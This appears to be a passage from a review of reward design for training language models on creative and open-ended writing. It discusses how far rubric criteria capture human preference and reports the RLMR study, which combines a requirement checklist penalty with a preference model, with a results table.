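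In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. Human annotators linked the missing part to qualities such as novelty and surprise, which are hard to specify.

One objection is that a better search might have found the missing criteria. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to look for criteria and estimated the value of those still undiscovered. If the last round of searching improved prediction by $G$, and a share $\mu$ of its proposals were new, then further searching should add at most about

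$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

plus an allowance for rare but valuable criteria. For example, if the last round added 1 point and 20% of its proposals were new, the rest should add about 0.25 points at most. This assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first.

The full model might also rely on clues that have nothing to do with quality, which would make the gap look too large. Spangher and colleagues tested for such clues and removed those they found, but they don't claim to have proved that what remains is human taste. The gap is still direct evidence against replacing a preference model of fiction with a rubric alone. The researchers also found that emphasizing written criteria more in a preference model made it capture less of the preference that the criteria didn't cover.

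### Combining a checklist with a preference model

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same creative-writing generator with different rewards. One was a scalar preference model fitted to 200,000 human choices. Another was a checklist of the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a compulsory opening sentence. A language model wrote the checklist and checked each output against it, and an output passed only if it met every requirement.

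Their own method combines the two. If an output breaks a requirement, it gets a penalty large enough to bring its score below the group's average. Suppose the preference model gives three texts scores of 9, 8 and 2, and the second text breaks the word limit. A penalty of 4 changes the scores to 9, 4 and 2, with an average of 5, so training reinforces only the first text.

| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Wins against reference texts | Complex instructions followed |
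|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% |
| Preference model only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% |
| Checklist only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% |
| Average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% |
| Preference model with penalty | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% |

(The paper's text gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for the preference model, which would still be better than the original.) Training on either reward alone improved what that reward measured and worsened what the other measured. By the end, the generator trained only on the preference model wrote over 1,400 tokens on average, which made word limits harder to meet. The checklist covered explicit requirements but not style or plot, so its poor result for writing quality doesn't show that a fuller rubric would fail.

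Machine judges supplied the first two columns of scores. People also compared outputs for 200 prompts, and the combined method won 45.5% of its comparisons against the preference model alone. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches that figure only if every other comparison was a tie and each tie counts as half a win. The human evaluation didn't include the checklist-only generator.

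None of these studies had people compare a generator trained on a full quality rubric with one trained on a preference model. Liao and colleagues' experiment comes closest, and it favours combining a checklist for requirements that someone can state with a preference model for the quality of the writing.
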